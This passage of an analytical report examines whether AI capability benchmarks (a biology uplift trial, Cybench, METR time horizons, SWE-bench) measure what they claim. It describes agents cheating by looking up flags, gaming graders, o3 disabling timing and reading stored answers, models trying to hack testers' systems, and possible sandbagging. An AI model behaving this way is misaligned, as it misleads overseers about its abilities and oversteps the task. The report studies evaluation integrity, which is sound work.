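| | Original coding | From the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% | 41% |

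Under the original coding, which considered only materials, four of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't complete the task had a plan that could not have worked. In the recount, 31 did, of whom 27 used the wrong combination and four used the right combination with the wrong method. Better advice could have fixed the cause of about two thirds of the 48 failures.

Tacit knowledge probably still mattered, since seventeen people had a workable plan and failed anyway. The 41% success rate among people with workable plans may also overstate how well the others would have done with one, because people who chose well may have been more careful or more able in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the wrong plan might have failed at the bench even with the right one.

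Their recount also covers only the group with models, so it helps explain why so few people in that group succeeded but can't show whether the internet group made as many planning mistakes. Hong and colleagues had found that people with models requested materials sooner but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. They also noted that the models often gave wrong answers at this stage, which a beginner has no easy way to recognize.

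Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a safeguard and that the term covers very different skills. They consider basic manual techniques a weak barrier, since they estimate that a beginner can learn them in days with supervision or weeks without it. They consider diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented a real barrier, because they estimate that it takes years of experience.

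The trial supports part of this argument, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher. But learning one technique is much easier than completing a sequence of them, and only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Jia and colleagues also point to the many thousands of students who learn laboratory skills each year, but most of those students have teachers and working protocols, which the participants lacked.

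If bad advice caused many of the failures, newer models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several important mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and cope much better with badly written prompts. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. These findings are about the quality of the advice, and measuring how many more beginners would succeed by following it would require a trial with a new group.

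Recent results on computer-based tasks support the same conclusion. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three practical biology tasks. Excluding refusals, every model beat the median human expert on all three. On two of the tasks, at least one model scored perfectly in all ten runs. The experts averaged between 20% and 33%. As with SQuAD, the human score should be treated with some caution, because between nine and 13 people did each task, they were paid $200 and had a five-hour limit, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology.

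Liu and colleagues also tested one task in a laboratory. A person gave the model o4-mini the manufacturer's directions and photographs of the equipment. The model wrote instructions for a robot, and the person passed back any error messages. The robot carried out the work correctly in all three attempts. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, where it often failed to check its own work. In this case, the benchmark score underestimated what the model could do in practice.

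Participants in Active Site's trial could use o4-mini too. The robot experiment was an easier test, since the person helping the model supplied the right information and the robot did the manual work. Three successes are also too few to estimate a success rate, because a method that works 60% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Still, the experiment shows that the same model can be much more useful when someone gives it the right information and a machine does the manual work.

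### A real ability that may not be enough

VCT is meant to measure practical knowledge of virology. A model could have all of that knowledge and still fail to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, so the trial's result doesn't mean that models pass VCT by taking shortcuts. A choices-only baseline could not detect this gap between knowing virology and making a beginner competent in the laboratory.

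One feature of test questions does resemble a shortcut. The expert who writes a troubleshooting question chooses which details to include and describes them in the right technical terms. In a laboratory, noticing those details is a large part of the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. A good score on a well-written question can therefore depend on help from the person who wrote it, which a beginner in a laboratory won't have.

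*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models without that help. The benchmark, which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks based on real laboratory decisions. An AI agent gets the records the laboratory had at the time and must decide what to do next, without being told which records matter. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. When the researchers added one-sentence hints, the agents' answers showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to see that it applied.

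The agents are probably somewhat better than these scores suggest. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, which lowers scores just as selecting items for an adversarial set does. They also graded agents against what the laboratory had decided, though another choice might have been just as good. The effect of the hints is harder to attribute to these methods, and it suggests that the gap between knowing and doing appears before any laboratory work begins.

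Test makers could measure part of that gap cheaply by rewriting VCT questions as a confused beginner might ask them, with important details missing and irrelevant ones added, and comparing the scores with those on the original wording. A large drop would suggest that the original score overstates how much the model would help a novice. It would be weaker evidence about experts, who can supply the details themselves.

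No such test can replace trials with people. Miller and colleagues had over 100 systems to compare, so they could work out how SQuAD scores related to performance on other text. In Active Site's trial, one group had access to many models at once, so the trial provides only one comparison between benchmark scores and laboratory results. It can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher on VCT would help beginners more.

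### What another trial would need to test

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people think they do. A trial for every new model would be impractical, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial. Waiting six months for the next trial is reasonable only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

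The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staffing the trial was harder than funding it, because it took four people more than a year of full-time work. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards can take months to develop.

This trial could have overestimated or underestimated the danger. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps into one project. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem.

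Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. By the end of the trial, participants with access to the models thought the models had helped less than they had expected in the second week, while those without access had become more confident that models would have helped.

The largest gap in the evidence is about people who already have laboratory skills. An experienced biologist can spot bad advice and doesn't need to learn basic techniques, so a model with the same VCT score might help them much more than it helped these students, or it might help less because they already know most of what it would tell them. In trials that Anthropic has reported, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with a model than with the internet alone, but they didn't carry the plans out. Righetti expects laboratory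 trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit and partly because success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the first results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They did so before the SecureBio and RAND recount showed how many of the failures had begun with a bad plan.

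## Hacking tests passed by looking up the answer

An AI agent can hack a practice computer by itself, so a test can measure the hacking directly, without volunteers or a laboratory. Most of these tests hide a piece of text, called a flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. The agent passes if it submits the flag. When researchers gave 22 models web access and no rule about how to use it, more than a third of the passes on one well-known test involved cheating, usually a search for someone else's solution.

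### What a flag proves

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In one task, the flag is on the server of a website that asks for a password and one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's program to study, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The copy reveals a working login, and the part that checks the codes has a bug. An agent that spots both can get into the real site and read the flag. The agent enters a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. At the end, a program compares its answer with the right one and awards one point or none.

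The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

A correct flag proves that the agent obtained the text, but not how it did so. After a competition, players and organizers often publish write-ups of their solutions, and some of these include the flag. Later runs of the test use the same flag, so an agent with web access may be able to copy it from a write-up without attacking anything.

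In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old test records for passes of this kind. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the results into two categories:

- **Solution contamination:** the model gets hold of information that reveals the solution, such as a write-up. This accounted for at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs, where a run is one attempt at one task.
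- **Grader gaming:** the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. On a test called CVE-Bench, some agents had to disable a server through a particular known flaw. They flooded it with data instead, and the grader gave them credit because the server had stopped responding. At least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of the test passed by gaming the grader.

Guessing, which inflates multiple-choice scores, did not help the models on Cybench. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess a flag at least once, and none had succeeded.

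Both categories are shortcuts, but they are easier to observe than BERT's reliance on word overlap, because an agent has to act to find a write-up and those actions stay in the record of the run.

### The same tasks under three instructions

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) used such records to test whether telling models not to cheat makes a difference. The researchers, who work at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model tried each task once under each of three instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. In every run, the agent could search the web and had up to 30 minutes.

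The first version of the instruction did not mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's files. The severe version listed the prohibited actions and warned that a correct flag obtained through any of them would count as a failure.

The researchers then checked every run in four stages:

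1. A language model read the whole record and looked for two kinds of cheating: searching for published solutions, and probing the test's own infrastructure for the answer.
2. A program scanned the record for suspicious commands and search terms, because the language model sometimes missed them in long records.
3. The language model reconsidered the cases where the program had found something it had not.
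4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

Searching for a solution to the particular challenge counted as cheating, even if the search found nothing, but looking up a general technique or a manual did not. The researchers left out 23 runs under the standard instruction because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without trying.

The pass rate below counts every correct flag. The clean solve rate counts only those with no sign of cheating in the record:

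| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Clean solve rate | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

With no rule against it, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tests. GPT-5.4 had the most inflated score, passing ten tests but solving only two without cheating.

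The severe instruction cut the number of runs with a prohibited web search from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent probed the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one test by cheating. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and noted that it should not read it, then read it about 80 messages later.

A blog post by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the instructions made four models cheat more. The paper more cautiously attributes such increases to chance. When a model attempted the same task without cheating under two instructions, the outcome changed 18.9% of the time. Over 23 tasks, that produces a typical difference of √(23 × 0.189), or about two passes, so a gap of up to four tasks between two runs of the same model may be due to chance.

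### More clean solves when cheating was forbidden

The obvious way to correct an inflated score is to subtract the cheated passes. For Claude Opus 4.8, that would reduce 19 passes to eight clean solves. But when the standard instruction forbade cheating, the same model solved 20 of the 23 tasks cleanly. Other models with many cheated passes also improved:

| Model | Passes, no rule | Clean solves, no rule | Clean solves, standard | Clean solves, severe |
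|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |

For the 21 models with usable runs under both of the first two instructions, the standard rule cut cheated passes from 75 to 30 and raised clean solves from 130 to 174. Total passes barely changed, from 205 to 204. This is what we would expect if models had often looked up answers to tasks they could have solved themselves, much as BERT relied on word overlap although it could use word order. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the task without cheating.

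On some tasks the models evidently did need to cheat. With no rule, they passed three of the cryptography tasks 20 times in total, and every pass involved cheating. Across all three instructions, only one of 195 runs on these tasks solved the task without cheating. On two other tasks, all 20 passes with no rule also involved cheating, but under the severe instruction models solved them nine times without cheating. Subtracting the cheated passes therefore gives about the right estimate of the models' ability on the first three tasks, but too low an estimate on the other two.

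Clean solves rose by 42 between no rule and the severe instruction. Honest work replacing cheated passes also cannot explain the whole increase, because 15 of those solves came from two tasks on which no earlier pass had involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected effort toward real problem-solving. Some of the change may be due to chance or to developers updating their models during the study.

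Even when a model solves a task with no sign of looking up the answer, the result can overstate its ability. The tasks date from 2022 to 2024, and all the models are newer, so a model may have learned a published solution in training. It could then repeat that solution from memory, and an audit of its actions during the test would not reveal this.

Developers' own Cybench scores are hard to interpret for the same reasons. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. In their study, the model solved 17 of 23 tasks cleanly under the severe instruction. The time limits and other conditions may have differed, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's figure came from lookups. But none of the four developers in the study that test hacking ability reported checking those results for cheating.

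### Using a tool that the testers supplied

Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents a web search tool and, in a third of the runs, did not forbid looking up the solution. It seems unfair to call an agent's use of the tool cheating. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) note in *CTFusion* that human players normally begin a challenge by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases. Cybench's creators offered web search as one of their standard set-ups. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its earlier Cybench prompts never told models not to look up flags.

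This is a good argument against treating the 37.1% as a measure of dishonesty. A model told only to find the flag may reasonably treat a search as part of the job. The runs with the severe instruction are better evidence of whether a model is willing to break rules, and cheating was much rarer in those runs.

Players in the original competition could not read a write-up of the solution, because nobody had published one yet. Someone attacking a company through an undiscovered flaw won't find one either. A score that depends on write-ups is therefore a bad guide to how the model would do against such a target, whether or not anyone told the model the rules. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating likewise depends on whether the behavior undermines what the test is meant to measure.

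Banning the web completely may make an agent score below what it could do in practice, since real attackers read manuals, install software and look up known flaws. CAISI now lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved websites. It also states the rules in the prompt. If the rules are vague, a model that interprets them loosely can outscore a more capable one that interprets them strictly.

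### Why the estimates run from 0.3% to 37%

Other reviews found much less cheating than Kouremetis and colleagues did, partly because they counted different things. One was the Meerkat audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as the closest precedent for their study. Another was *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. It reported on five models in AISI's own hacking tests.

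| Review | What it counted | Share of passes | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes due to a lookup | not given | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes by lookup or by overwriting tests | 3.4% | not given |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Passes with any sign of cheating | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe | Passes with any sign of cheating | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | All attempts to cheat | not applicable | 33.0% |
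| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe | All attempts to cheat | not applicable | 8.5% |
| AISI | All attempts to cheat | not applicable | 7.8% to 14.1% |

Meerkat's 3.4% (16 of 464 successful Cybench runs) is not far below the 5.9% of passes that involved cheating under the severe instruction.

CAISI's figure of 0.3% is harder to reconcile, because 15.4% of all runs is still about 50 times higher. CAISI's prompts had no rule against lookups either, so the lack of a rule can't explain the difference. CAISI confirmed only four such passes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the nine other models it checked, which were mostly older or weaker. Its agents also had to reach the web through general-purpose commands, while Dreadnode's had a search tool. And CAISI counted a pass only if the lookup had produced the answer, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass whose record contained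 a cheating attempt. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of web access on an older benchmark, NYU CTF Bench. They ran the same kind of agent with and without a search tool, using three models on 180 tasks. The agent had 130 successes out of 540 (24.07%) with the tool and 68 (12.59%) without it, a difference of 62. The records of the agent with web access contained 71 cases of cheating, and in 63 of them it had copied the flag directly, so lookups could account for the entire gain.

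Lee and colleagues also told an agent without the search tool not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" or direct information about the task. Its successes fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360. They think much of its earlier success probably came from remembering published solutions. But an agent that took the instruction literally might also have avoided its general knowledge of security, so the drop is weak evidence of memorization. Clean solves rose under Kouremetis and colleagues' narrower instructions, which banned particular actions.

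AISI's tests had explicit rules, and its figures include failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026), models tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs). The comparable figures from Kouremetis and colleagues are 18.6% under the standard instruction and 8.5% under the severe one, so the two studies roughly agree.

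AISI's rates are lower limits, since the language model that checked the records may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace this check, because they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reads records by hand before publishing a capability result, and reports that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. A model can therefore try to cheat on 14% of runs and still get an accurate score, provided that the testers catch the attempts that succeed.

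Reading the records can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier review of 6,390 runs by nine models on its private hacking tasks, AISI found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its results could not show whether it could do the tasks it had refused.

### When the unintended route is a real attack

Unlike a shortcut on a reading test, an unplanned route on a hacking test can require the skill the test is meant to measure. In one AISI run, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. The Decoder also mentions that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark. Neither episode would count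 as a clean solve, but neither is a sign of weak hacking ability.

Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, gives a more ordinary example from the security company Enclave. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in the company's benchmark. A review of its commands confirmed that it used the planned attack on six of them and found another working route into the other five. A tester who rejected every unplanned route would have cut its score from 11 to six.

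Enclave's benchmark also includes four targets whose flaws the company had repaired, and the model broke into none of them. These targets work like the edited items in a contrast set. If the model had found a general way to fool the grader, it would probably have appeared to succeed on them too.

### Attacks with no published solution

Today's models may still be good hackers even if their Cybench scores are inflated. A newly discovered flaw in real software is much better evidence of skill than a flag, because there is no write-up to find and the software's maintainers can check that the flaw exists. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed such evidence for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 so they could secure their software.

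The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

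One of the hardest cases was curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the clearest advance was in exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 hacking tests, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The index includes Cybench, but much of the improvement came from newer tests where models were not yet close to the maximum score.

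Live competitions are another source of tasks without write-ups. Lee and colleagues entered AI agents in five of them in 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, although competition ratings suggested that the two sets were about equally difficult. The three models finished in the same order on both. Leaderboard systems also mostly kept their order when Miller and colleagues wrote new SQuAD questions. The old benchmark overstated the models' ability but still ranked them correctly, though three models are too few to support a firm conclusion about ranking.

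People working with AI did much better. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2025 contest in which the best AI-assisted team solved 32 of 36 new challenges. A team without AI solved all 36, but the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The testing company Irregular builds challenges from real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to success. These are the success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

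| Challenge level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Some of the challenges involve known flaws, so looking up information could still help with those. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests the levels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. Even so, the newer model's gains at three of the four levels are too large to dismiss as an effect of old write-ups.

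AISI tests whether agents can carry out longer attacks on simulated networks, getting through a series of weaknesses to reach a goal. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a second network, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. AISI has since built a harder network. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December 2026 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten it.

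## Autonomy tests and the difference between passing and finishing the work

Autonomy evaluations measure how much work an AI system can finish without help. AISI's simulated network attacks are one example, but they test only hacking. METR tests a wider range of technical work, and Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists three dangers METR had in mind when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. A model might automate AI research and so speed up AI progress, copy itself to other computers and keep running there outside its developer's control, or sabotage the work people give it. The first two would probably take days of unsupervised work, so a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to manage either.

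Most of these tests use software tasks that a program can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six attempts at each task for every model, about 1,000 runs in all. Marking that many by hand would be slow and expensive. Automatic scoring also lets METR give people the same tasks under the same rules. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) concedes that real work rarely comes with automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can check the result. Models may therefore improve faster on the test tasks than on other work, even if they never see a test item in training.

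### How a time horizon is calculated

Kwa and colleagues measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon isn't how long the model can keep working, since models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

1. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.
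2. They paid experienced professionals to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks they had no human times and used their own estimates.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

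P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *h*/4^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of around two hours.

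A few gamed passes can change the horizon a great deal. In this invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a task of each length, and a reviewer later finds that it cheated on four of the passes:

| Task length | Passes as first scored | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 9 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 4 |

Fitting the curve to the first set of scores gives a horizon of about 20 hours. The horizon is about 10 hours if the reviewer counts the four cheated passes as failures, and about 14 if the reviewer discards them. Counting them as failures lowers the overall pass rate only from 80% to 72%, but it halves the horizon because all the cheating was on the longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. The 20-hour figure is also longer than any task in the set, so it relies on the curve keeping its shape beyond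 the data.

A model's time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people as well as on which tasks the model passes. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for other work, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to one to three hours of work for someone who already knew the code.

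The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

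### The newest estimates and the longest tasks

METR's horizon estimates have grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about a work week:

| Model | METR estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours | not given here |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
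| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | not given here |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | not given here |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimate is so imprecise because models had nearly reached the top of the test. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

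The GPT-5.6 Sol figure depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheated runs. METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheated runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks are left with no data.

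As on Cybench, a model that cheated on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. METR did not treat any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

METR searches the records with language models and keywords to find cheating, and several people check the flagged runs. The longest tasks seem to need the most checking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the passes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may also hold back on some tests, which would make their scores too low.

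METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the GPT-6 Astra figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

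The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the people METR timed were consistently slow or fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would stay the same.

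The update also included research tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cheating on research tasks

METR had been finding cheating in its tests for more than a year before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what OpenAI's o3 did on HCAST, a set of varied software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in machine-learning research. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

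In one case, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. The model's program first disabled a step the scorer needed for accurate timing. It then searched the scorer's memory for the stored answer and returned it, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. CAISI would call this grader gaming.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or about 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests RE-Bench may have encouraged the behavior by letting the model see the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different agent set-up, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

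Both rates are probably too low. METR tried two ways of finding cheating in a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model that read the records found four cases, and a check for suspiciously high scores found three. Two cases were found by both methods, so there were five in all. If the methods were independent, the best estimate of the total would be 4 × 3/2, or six. Both methods probably miss subtle cheating, in which case the true number is higher.

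Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on a research task that METR ran 20 times with each of several prompts. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. That is a difference of three runs, which chance could easily produce. The model also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research. On Cybench, a rule against looking up solutions cut cheating sharply, but those tests used newer models and banned specific actions.

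When METR described o3's plan for the timing task back to it and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, so the cheating wasn't simply a misunderstanding. People who took METR's tests had a cash incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

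### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

An agent can also pass an autonomy test honestly and still leave work for someone else to finish. In an open-source software project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version. They expect the change to work and to be readable, documented and covered by new tests.

In 2025, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* compared automatic scoring with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers read the code and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, poor formatting and low-quality code. Only about seven solutions passed, so the true share of passing solutions that were ready to merge could still have been as high as a third.

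A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had maintainers review nearly 300 changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human-written changes too. But unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so some rejected changes may have needed only a small revision.

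The changes in that study were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It has 500 problems from open-source projects such as Django, a tool for building websites. The agent gets a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code as it was before a human fixed it. A program then runs tests that the agent can't see. The name includes "Verified" because OpenAI had people check the problems in 2024 to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

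In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems and their published fixes had been in models' training data, which made scores too high. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned.

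Those flawed tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that wrote correct code every time could lose up to 16 points because of them, while an agent that remembered the original fixes would lose none. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. The two flaws don't cancel out, because they affect different problems and help some models more than others.

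In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a test that is closer to the maintainers' standard because it grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 49.1%. Leading models can evidently produce work of this standard about half the time. METR's early review found no work that met the standard, but it used different tasks and judges, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

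### Real work at a research organization

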